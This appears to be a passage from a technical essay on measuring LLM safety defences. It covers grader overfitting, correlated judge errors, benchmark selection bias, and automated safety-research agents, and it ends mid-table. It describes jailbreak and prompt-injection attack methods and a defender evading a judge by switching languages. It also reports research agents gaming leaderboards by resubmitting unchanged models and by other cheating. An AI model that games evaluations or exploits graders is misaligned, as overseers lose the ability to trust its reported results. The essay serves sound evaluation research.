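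| Test set | Before training | Trained with WildGuard | Trained with Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |

The paper reports that training with Qwen3Guard "still improves 8 of 11 metrics". That count compares the last column with the one before it, so it shows that training with Qwen3Guard worked slightly better than training with WildGuard. Comparing the last column with the model before training shows whether the gains survive a change of grader. That comparison is more favourable to the paper, with 10 of the 11 metrics improving. The exception was compliance with harmless requests, which fell slightly, from 99.2% to 97.6%.

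This is good evidence that self-play can produce gains that also appear under a different grader. It is weaker evidence about the paper's main result, the model trained with WildGuard. If that model had learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes on a large scale, WildGuard would probably have scored it higher than the model trained with Qwen3Guard, and it did not. But training with Qwen3Guard may simply work better, and that advantage could hide some overfitting to WildGuard. Scoring both models with Qwen3Guard as well would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also can't detect harmful answers that both guards miss.

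### New attacks with new graders

The second reply uses attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and graders that were not used in training. Besides PAIR, the researchers used X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns, and AutoDAN, which creates new attacks by recombining and altering earlier ones. The table shows the ASR for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 before and after training.

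| Model | X-Teaming, graded by GPT-4o | PAIR, graded by HarmBench classifier | AutoDAN, graded by HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| 7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| 14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

All nine results improved, which would be surprising if the defence had learned only to fool WildGuard. The PAIR results are the most convincing because the attack success rate fell by 39% to 51% of its starting value at every size.

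X-Teaming provides less support, partly because the test used only 50 harmful behaviours, so each accounts for two percentage points. The falls for the two larger models amount to four and five behaviours, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also planned the X-Teaming attacks that it later graded, so the attacker and grader were not independent.

The two tests in this experiment used different attacks and different graders. For the 7B model, training reduced the ASR by about 41% of its starting value on WildGuardTest's jailbreaks but by only 9% on X-Teaming. Attacks over several turns may be harder to resist, or WildGuard may overstate the improvement. To tell which, someone would have to grade the same X-Teaming conversations with both WildGuard and GPT-4o.

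### Benchmarks with preset labels

Liu and colleagues' third reply is that four benchmarks (XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench) use their own predefined labels "rather than any guard model". But those labels describe the requests. A label might record, for example, that a question is harmful and should be refused. A grader still has to decide whether each new answer is a refusal.

According to their paper's appendix, Liu and colleagues used a safety evaluation tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and sent the first 512 tokens of each answer to a "harmfulness or refusal classifier". The appendix does not name the classifier for each benchmark, but two of Ai2's reports on its own models suggest it was WildGuard. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses WildGuard to decide whether answers to a set of tests including DAN are refusals, and *Olmo 3* (2025) does the same for XSTest. If Liu and colleagues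 kept the tool's usual grader, their third reply relies on the same classifier that supplied the reward.

The claim that Self-RedTeam improved results on all four benchmarks has exceptions too. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. A version of that model with its refusal behaviour removed went from answering 98.8% of the harmless questions on XSTest to 92.0%.

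Together, the first two replies make it unlikely that the gains are only an artefact of WildGuard, but they leave the size of the gains uncertain. The third reply adds little.

### AdvGRPO and its separate judge

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a related method called AdvGRPO. The Microsoft researchers trained separate attacker and defender models in alternation. GPT-4.1 supplied the judgements behind all the training rewards, and other graders scored the final tests.

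For each harmful request, GPT-4.1 gives the defender's answer three marks from 0 to 10: how well it fits the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attacker's reward is

A = a × (c + d) / 200

and the defender's is 1 − A. A relevant, harmful and detailed answer with full marks makes A equal to 1 and leaves the defender with nothing. If GPT-4.1 misses the harm entirely but recognises the detail, A is 0.5, so the defender still loses half its reward. The detail mark therefore gives some protection against a blind spot about harm. The cost is that a detailed and perfectly safe answer to the same request is penalised just as much.

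Bullwinkel and colleagues also guarded against the defender evading the judge by switching languages, which might have earned it high rewards. They set the defender's reward to zero if the request was in English but more than 30% of the letters in the answer were from a non-Latin alphabet. A fixed rule like this can only close loopholes that the developers know about.

The table shows the ASR for Qwen 2.5 7B as the defender. The results for the model before training, for Self-RedTeam and for AdvGame (another method that trains an attacker and a defender together) come from the 2025 AdvGame paper.

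| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues used Ai2's evaluation tool with the classifier recommended for each benchmark. For some benchmarks, this was probably WildGuard, which had no role in AdvGRPO's training. The large falls in attack success rate (ASR) are therefore less likely to result from overfitting to the grader than Self-RedTeam's main results. The researchers also used the training reward to choose which version of the defender to keep, so the test graders did not influence that choice.

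The remaining weakness on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, seems to have a different cause. AdvGRPO's attackers came to rely on a few kinds of story, mostly thrillers and crime novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender learned too little about other attacks. Changing the grader would not give the defender a wider range of attacks to learn from.

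Self-RedTeam looks much weaker in this table than in its own paper. On DAN, for example, the two papers give nearly the same ASR before training, but after training Liu and colleagues report 22.2% and this table shows 36.6%. Differences other than the graders are the more likely explanation. The AdvGame paper came out before the ICML version of Self-RedTeam, so it may have tested an earlier model. It also found that Self-RedTeam lowered accuracy on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 89.9% to 80.0%, whereas Liu and colleagues found no such fall. Multiple-choice questions need no judge, so at least part of the discrepancy must come from the model or the way the researchers ran it.

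### How often two graders miss the same answer

The final grader provides an independent check only if it makes different mistakes from the grader used in training. A grader with a different name, or from a different company, may still make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two graders each miss a share p of harmful answers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same answer with probability p². If the misses have a correlation r, the probability is

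p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of the two graders' misses, which is how much more often they miss the same answer than they would by chance. With p = 10% and r = 0.6, both graders miss 1% + 5.4% = 6.4% of harmful answers, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated.

Dividing by p gives the second grader's miss rate on the answers that the first one missed: p + r × (1 − p), or 64%. In the blind-spot example, those are the only harmful answers left after training, and the true ASR is 3%. A second grader with a miss rate of 10% and unrelated errors would find 90% of them, giving a measured ASR of 2.7%. If its errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the first grader's, it would find 36%, giving a measured ASR of 1.1%, although its overall miss rate before training was the same.

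Few studies have measured such correlations for safety graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found shared errors among them, but the more detailed evidence comes from other tasks.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language-model judges on a labelling task, with individual pairs ranging from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If k judges have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much independent evidence as

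k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

judges. For this panel the answer is 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower mean correlation of 0.206 in a panel of ten, which makes it worth 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Safety evaluators can't put these correlations directly into the formula for missed answers, because the correlations cover all of a judge's errors and the formula requires the correlation between misses on harmful answers. Graders might share many false alarms but few misses, or the reverse.

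### What makes models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

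Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic architecture mattered more than accuracy. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

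A model from a different company is therefore a reasonable first choice for a second grader, but an evaluator still has to check whether the two graders make the same errors. Replacing an old grader with a more accurate one should reduce the number of harmful answers missed overall, but the remaining misses may overlap more with those of other strong models.

Voting does not reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. In a safety evaluation, counting an answer as harmful whenever any grader flags it would catch more harmful answers than a vote, but it would also include every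 grader's false alarms.

These results come from questions with several wrong options, where many models can choose the same plausible but wrong one. A grader that outputs either "harmful" or "harmless" has only one possible wrong answer per item, so the 60% and 87% have no direct equivalent in safety grading.

### Preference leakage

A defence can also become linked to its grader through training data. Developers often train one model on answers written by another, and the second model picks up the first one's style as well as the content. If a model related to the first later acts as the judge, it may favour that style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three relationships between the model that writes the data and the judge: they can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or have been trained on its answers, or both can belong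 to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other in pairs, on general questions from two public benchmarks. For each student, the researchers compared its win rate with its own teacher as judge (own) with its win rate when the other student's teacher was the judge (other):

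bias = (own − average) / average

A student's bias is its win rate when its own teacher judges, minus its average win rate across the two teachers, divided by that average. A student that wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other averages 50%, so its bias is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The preference leakage score is the mean bias of the two students in a pair.

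The scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. At 37.1%, if both students have the same bias, each wins more than twice as often when its own teacher is the judge as when the other teacher is. All eight scores for pairs that included Gemini were above 13%, but the four for the GPT-4o and Llama pair were between −1.5% and 2.3%. A score near zero does not prove that the judges are fair, because the formula only compares them with each other. If both judges favour the same student equally, the score is zero.

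Bias was greater for smaller students and for those trained on a larger share of one model's answers. It was stronger on subjective questions than on objective ones. Li and colleagues did not test safety defences, but a developer who trains a model on refusals written by GPT-4o and grades it with GPT-4o creates the same relationship between student and grader. The risk is probably greatest for borderline answers, such as polite, partial help, where the grader has to use judgement.

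### A grader-swap test

To measure how much a result depends on the grader, an evaluator can change the grader and keep everything else fixed:

1. Run the same attacks on the model before and after training, and save every answer.
2. Grade both sets of answers with the training grader and with at least one grader that had no part in training or in choosing the final version.
3. Have people label the answers on which the graders disagree.
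4. Have people label a random sample of the answers that every grader passed, in case the graders share a blind spot.
5. Use the labels to calculate each grader's recall and false-positive rate separately for the model before and after training.

In the blind-spot example, the test would give these results if no grader raised false alarms:

| Who grades the 1,000 answers | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
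|---|---|---|
| Training grader | 270 | 0 |
| Second grader, unrelated misses | 270 | 27 |
| Second grader, correlation 0.6 | 270 | 11 |
| People who make no mistakes | 300 | 30 |

ASR falls by a similar amount with every grader, between 24 and 27 percentage points. The difference between graders is in the answers that remain, which are also the ones an attacker would look for, so an evaluator who compared only the size of the improvement would miss it.

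False alarms make those answers harder to find. If the second grader wrongly flags 1% of the 970 harmless answers, it adds about ten false alarms to the 11 harmful answers it finds in the third row. The measured ASR counts both, so people need to read the flagged answers to tell them apart. They also need to read a sample of the passed answers, which still include 19 harmful ones. A random sample of 100 would contain about two.

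Two details can undermine the test. Many attack programs stop as soon as their own judge scores an answer as a success. AdvGRPO's training, for instance, ends a conversation when GPT-4.1 scores an answer above 0.9. If the evaluator saves only the last answer, the first judge has influenced which answer the second judge grades. Different graders can also miss the same harmful text because they all receive the same shortened answer. If a test cuts answers off at 512 tokens, no grader can flag harmful instructions that come later.

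For Self-RedTeam, the test would regrade the saved answers of the original model and the WildGuard-trained model using Qwen3Guard, the HarmBench classifier and human graders. This would show how much of the reported improvement depends on WildGuard, without any new training or attacks. It would not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who has found the blind spot, because the saved attacks were not designed to exploit it.

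## Choosing defences by their benchmark scores

A test can leak into a defence even when developers never train on the test's requests, attacks or grader. This happens when they build several versions of the defence, score each one on the same benchmark and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Every score depends partly on chance, and chance has usually lowered the chosen version's score more than the others'.

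Suppose developers build 50 variants of a filter, all with a true ASR of 20%, and score each variant on 100 independent test cases. One score has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The lowest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors below the true rate, which gives 20 − 2.25 × 4 = 11%. (This uses the bell curve as an approximation. An exact calculation gives 11.5%.) The developers would announce that they had almost halved the ASR, although the winning variant is no better than the other 49.

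Trying fewer variants helps only a little, since the best of ten would still show about 14%. Larger tests help more. With 1,000 cases per variant, the best of 50 would show about 17%.

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing by score does find better ones. If the true ASRs vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the variant with the lowest measured ASR out of 50 will score about 7% on average, but its true ASR will be about 14%. About half of its apparent improvement over the average variant is therefore luck.

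The effect is weaker when all the variants face the same test cases, as they usually do. Some cases are hard for every variant and others are easy for every variant, so the scores rise and fall together. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of r, the lowest score is on average

true ASR − 2.25 × standard error × √(1 − r)

With r = 0.75, the best of the 50 equal variants would show 15.5% instead of 11%. If every variant failed on exactly the same cases, r would be 1 and all the variants would have the same score, so there would be nothing to gain from choosing among them. Even when variants share the same 100 cases, those cases may happen to be easy to defend against, which would make every variant look safer than it is.

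A fresh test removes the selection effect. If the developers run the winning variant on 100 new cases from the same source, it will score 20% on average, with a standard error of 4 points. But if they dislike the result and run the second-best variant on the same new cases, they are selecting again.

### Reusing a test safely

New test cases are expensive, particularly if skilled people have to write the attacks, so developers want to reuse them. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests allow this if the developers list all their variants in advance. But most developers look at the first scores before deciding what to build next, which those corrections do not cover. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method for this case, in which developers query the holdout set (the data reserved for testing) only through a program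 that limits what they learn from it.

The program Thresholdout compares a variant's average result on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two averages are close, the developers learn only that. Otherwise, they get the holdout average with random noise added. The number of queries the program can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the variants overfit.

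Their other program, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a variant's ASR is below 10%. Its guarantee comes from counting. After k answers, the developers have seen one of at most 2^k possible sequences, so a given way of working can lead them to at most 2^k different next variants. If any one variant chosen in advance has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the variant they actually build next has a probability of at most

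2^k × β

For a variant with a true ASR of 20%, the probability of scoring 10% or less is about 0.6% with 100 cases. After ten answers, the limit is 1,024 × 0.6%, which is more than 100%, so it gives no guarantee. With 1,000 cases, the same limit is below one in a trillion.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a rule for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard changes a team's score only if a new entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so small lucky gains don't raise the score and reveal little about the test cases. The rule withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the rule's guarantee also depends on how briefly one can describe the feedback.

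A team can get around the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, with M accounts, keeping the error below ε takes a number of test cases roughly proportional to

M / ε³

For one account and an error of 5 percentage points, 1/ε³ is 8,000, while HarmBench has 510 behaviours. The 8,000 is only an order of magnitude because the formula leaves out constants. Guarantees like this cover the worst case, and ordinary reuse may do much less damage. The guarantees also protect only against fitting the particular test cases, not against differences between the benchmark's attacks or grader and those the defence will face.

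### Evidence from image recognition

The best evidence that reusing a benchmark can be fairly harmless comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original methods to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to somewhat larger gains on the new ones. If years of selection had mostly rewarded luck, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that reuse had not caused the fall.

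The classifiers' ranking held up, which is reassuring for a developer who only wants to choose the best one. But deciding whether a defence is safe enough requires knowing its failure rate, and the classifiers' failure rates changed a good deal.

There are also two reasons to expect more damage in tests of safety defences than in tests of image classifiers. First, safety test sets are much smaller. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 pictures, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with about 1.8 points for an ASR of 20% on HarmBench. Second, the correct label for a picture is fixed before the test, but a safety grader has to judge every new answer, so selection can also favour variants that benefit from the grader's mistakes.

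Attackers look for a defence's weak points. If selection has favoured a filter that stops the benchmark's attacks but not others, the filter could perform only slightly worse on a random sample of new attacks than on the benchmark, but much worse in practice.

### Agents that tune safety training

Software agents can now run this kind of selection much faster than people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that make small open models behave better. The paper covers ten failures, each studied separately. Two are the attacks discussed so far, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The others include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

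For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent reads earlier results and proposes a training method.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code against the rules. These ban the use of benchmark data and of text written by Claude or any other stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
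4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and posts the result to a leaderboard that all five agents can see.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If the result on even one benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero.

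After each submission, the agents saw the method's scores, including its result on each benchmark. The table shows how many methods each team tried and the score of the winner.

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed on the tuned benchmarks | Benchmark withheld from the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | MACHIAVELLI (text adventures), reward against ethics |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | DeceptionBench |
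| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | InjecAgent |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | StrongREJECT |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | SummEdits |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | SciQ science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | SYCON-Bench |

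An agent can overfit a benchmark without seeing its test examples. The paper says each agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because the agents knew the names of the tuned benchmarks but never saw the test examples. But in the example with 50 filters, the developers never saw a test case either, and the scores alone were enough to mislead them.

Some agents deliberately exploited this luck. A later review of 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 methods became a reported result.

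The agents also had to preserve general ability, but the check was loose. It rejected a method only if the score on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following fell by a statistically significant amount, roughly 11 to 13 points. Every winning method lowered the instruction-following score, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of the ten failures.

### One benchmark or several

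Chen and colleagues also had three teams of eight agents work on jailbreaks, tuning on one benchmark, different for each team. The median share of the gap closed by an agent's best method on its own benchmark was 69.3% for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. When the researchers ran each team's winner on the three scores it had not been tuned on, the average change was no more than 0.03 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1.

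According to the web version of the paper, one of those three scores measures how often the model answers harmless questions, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. A gain in safety could cancel out a loss in helpfulness. But for every team one score rose and two fell, so at least one of the two safety scores fell.

This experiment shows that success on one jailbreak benchmark may not carry over to another. It does not show whether the agents had fitted the particular test cases or only the type of attack in them. Testing on new cases made in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

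Tuning on one benchmark also encouraged the agents to make the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed it.

### How much of the gain survived

On the withheld benchmarks, the leading method for each of the ten failures outperformed the untrained model. The paper shows the size of these gains only in charts. Some of the benchmarks were also more demanding than others. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld test was another part of a benchmark that the agents had tuned on. For jailbreaks, it was StrongREJECT, with a different family of attacks and a different grader, so that result is better evidence for a general improvement.

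The prompt injection result is harder to interpret. In a separate run, agents tuned a method on one prompt injection benchmark alone and closed 70.9% of its gap. On two other benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the benchmark it was tuned on. But their chart also shows that it closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark withheld from the main experiment. A method can therefore do very well on InjecAgent and still fail on other prompt injections, so a good InjecAgent score is weak evidence of general resistance.

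The next check was to train larger models, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the originals, with the same methods. The gains on the withheld benchmarks persisted, which supports the claim that the training recipe transfers to larger models. The largest has 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for commercial systems.

Chen and colleagues used the withheld benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test in this way. With three equally good methods and 200 test cases, luck would raise the winner's score by about 3 points if the errors were independent. This effect is small, and much of it should disappear when someone trains a different model. The researchers say that the withheld benchmark became a validation set at this point, and that the final test was an audit with Petri.

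Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge here, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The agents' methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

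For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, using 100 conversations of three turns for each:

| Model audited | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained, bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained, 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained, middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained, winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

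The safest possible Petri score is 1, so the winning method for prompt injection removed 6.6 of a possible 7.7 points, or 86%, similar to the 79% of the gap it had closed on the tuned benchmarks. For deception, the winner removed 1.8 of 6.5 points, or 28%, compared with 82% on the tuned benchmarks. The two scales are not equivalent, and Petri's is harsher because a single bad moment determines the score. Still, much less of the gain seems to have carried over for deception than for prompt injection.

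Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect. Luck in the top scores could also contribute. Four methods per failure are too few to tell these explanations apart. Benchmark gains can also be misleading. The deception method from the bottom of the leaderboard slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the model significantly worse in the audit than it was before training.

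Models from one company proposed the training methods, checked the code, wrote the audits and graded them. If Claude models share a blind spot about deception, the agents may have missed the same problems as the judge. The ban on training with text written by Claude does reduce the risk of preference leakage. Repeating the audits with an auditor and a judge from another developer would show how much the results depend on Claude.

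### When the audit becomes the target

In three further experiments, the agents tuned their methods directly on Petri scores, so Petri was no longer an independent check. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the best score on the audit that guided the search, so an audit using a different method might show a larger difference between the two models.

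The other two experiments used open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The average Petri score over ten kinds of harm fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. The limit on excessive refusal constrained both searches. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt had more than twice the winner's safety score but refused too many harmless requests. Both winners barely met the limit, and Chen and colleagues accept that the larger model's pass "carries real measurement noise". When agents submit hundreds of models, some that refuse slightly too often will pass by luck, and the incentive to refuse makes such a model more likely to win.

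### The comparison with human researchers

Anthropic's announcement of the study compares the agents with experienced safety researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six people's proposals closed 20%. Twenty-eight researchers took part across seven of the failures, each with up to eight hours per idea.

The human researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 scores. The 85% is also an average of the best method from each of several runs, whereas the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. Anthropic says that Claude's best deception method, which closed 82% in the main run, did 20% better than the best human proposal, which means that proposal closed about 68%. The gap between the best methods is therefore about 14 points, compared with 65 between the averages.

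The timing supports the same reading. The agents needed 9.7 hours of trial and error to overtake the best human proposal on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, even though the human proposals were made without feedback. The average over all seven failures was 6.4 hours, but that includes some failures for which every human proposal had scored zero.

Luck explains only a small part of the 65 points. Suppose a team tunes on three benchmarks with 200 examples each, the untrained model scores 50% on each, and 150 equally good methods all have a true score of 90%. The highest-scoring method would then exceed its true result by roughly 6 or 7 points. Most of the agents' advantage must have come from real improvement on those benchmarks, as one would expect from anyone who can test an idea, see what failed and try again.

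Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of iteration and the upward bias from taking the best score, and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does support their claim that agents can test many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid people. A test of whether agents are better at inventing defences would have to give people the same access to scores, or compare the human proposals with the agents' first attempts.

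### The earlier study of weak supervision

An earlier study, published in April 2026, shows how such gains can shrink outside the original test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

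PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on the same task in five days. They could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and received a score each time, so the 0.97 comes from a test that had also guided their search.

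Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions reduced the agents' gaming of the scoring only when the limit was very tight, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks that had played no part in the search:

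| Method | PGR, mathematics | PGR, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method kept almost all of its gain in mathematics and about half in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second method made coding performance worse because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. Wen and colleagues adjusted the methods' settings for the new tasks, so selection may have slightly inflated even these results. Some agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they detected.

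Finally, the researchers tested only one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn a clear enough signal from the model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the method tested as the agents' most effective. According to the full report, however, that method had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about how the method that scored 0.97 would do at that scale.

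## How to hold attacks out of training

Developers who train a defence on attacks and keep the best-scoring version need a final test that played no part in either step. They get one by keeping certain attacks, datasets or attackers out of all training, tuning and selection, and using them only at the end. The claim that the result can support depends on what they held out. The designs below run roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

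| New in the test | Claim that a good result supports | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the same generator | The defence has not just memorised single attacks | Methods, scenarios and goals |
| A dataset | It does not depend on one collection's wording or format | Kinds of task and attack |
| A domain, such as coding | It carries over to another kind of work | The attacker and its methods |
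| An attack family | It stops methods that were absent from its training | The people or program behind the attacks |
| An attacker | It resists someone with different habits | Nothing in the attacks, but they may predate the defence |
| An attacker who starts after the developers freeze the defence | It withstands attacks designed against it, at the tested budget | The grader |

A test can be new in some respects but not others. An evaluator might choose a new domain but attack it with the program that wrote the training attacks, or recruit new people but only replay attacks they wrote a year earlier. The term "held-out" covers both cases, so a reader needs to know exactly what the training and the test had in common.

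Only the last design lets the attacker respond to the finished defence. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents, the original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. When an attacker could revise each injection in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. Repetition probably accounts for some of the increase, but the order of the models also changed. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.49% versus 2.05% succeeded) but resisted the revised ones much less well (65.23% versus 30.66%). A buyer who relied on a fixed set of attacks, even one carefully held out, would have chosen the wrong one of these two models.

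### GPT-Red in training and testing

OpenAI combined several of these designs in its work on GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the flagship), Terra and Luna. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker model that OpenAI used both to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and to test it.

OpenAI started GPT-Red as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play against varied defending models, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of one of its production models. In a typical scenario, GPT-Red could edit one tool result or a few unimportant files that the defending agent would read. It had a limited number of practice queries and sometimes saw everything the agent did in response. GPT-Red earned a reward if its final attack worked within the scenario's rules, and the defending models earned theirs by resisting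 the attack and finishing the user's task. OpenAI then had GPT-Red write attacks for GPT-5.6's training.

A low attack success rate (ASR) means little if the attacker is weak, and GPT-Red appears to be strong. OpenAI copied the scenarios of a 2025 prompt injection competition and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

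The tests of GPT-5.6 against indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an agent reads) were as follows:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | The individual attacks | Robustness above 50% |
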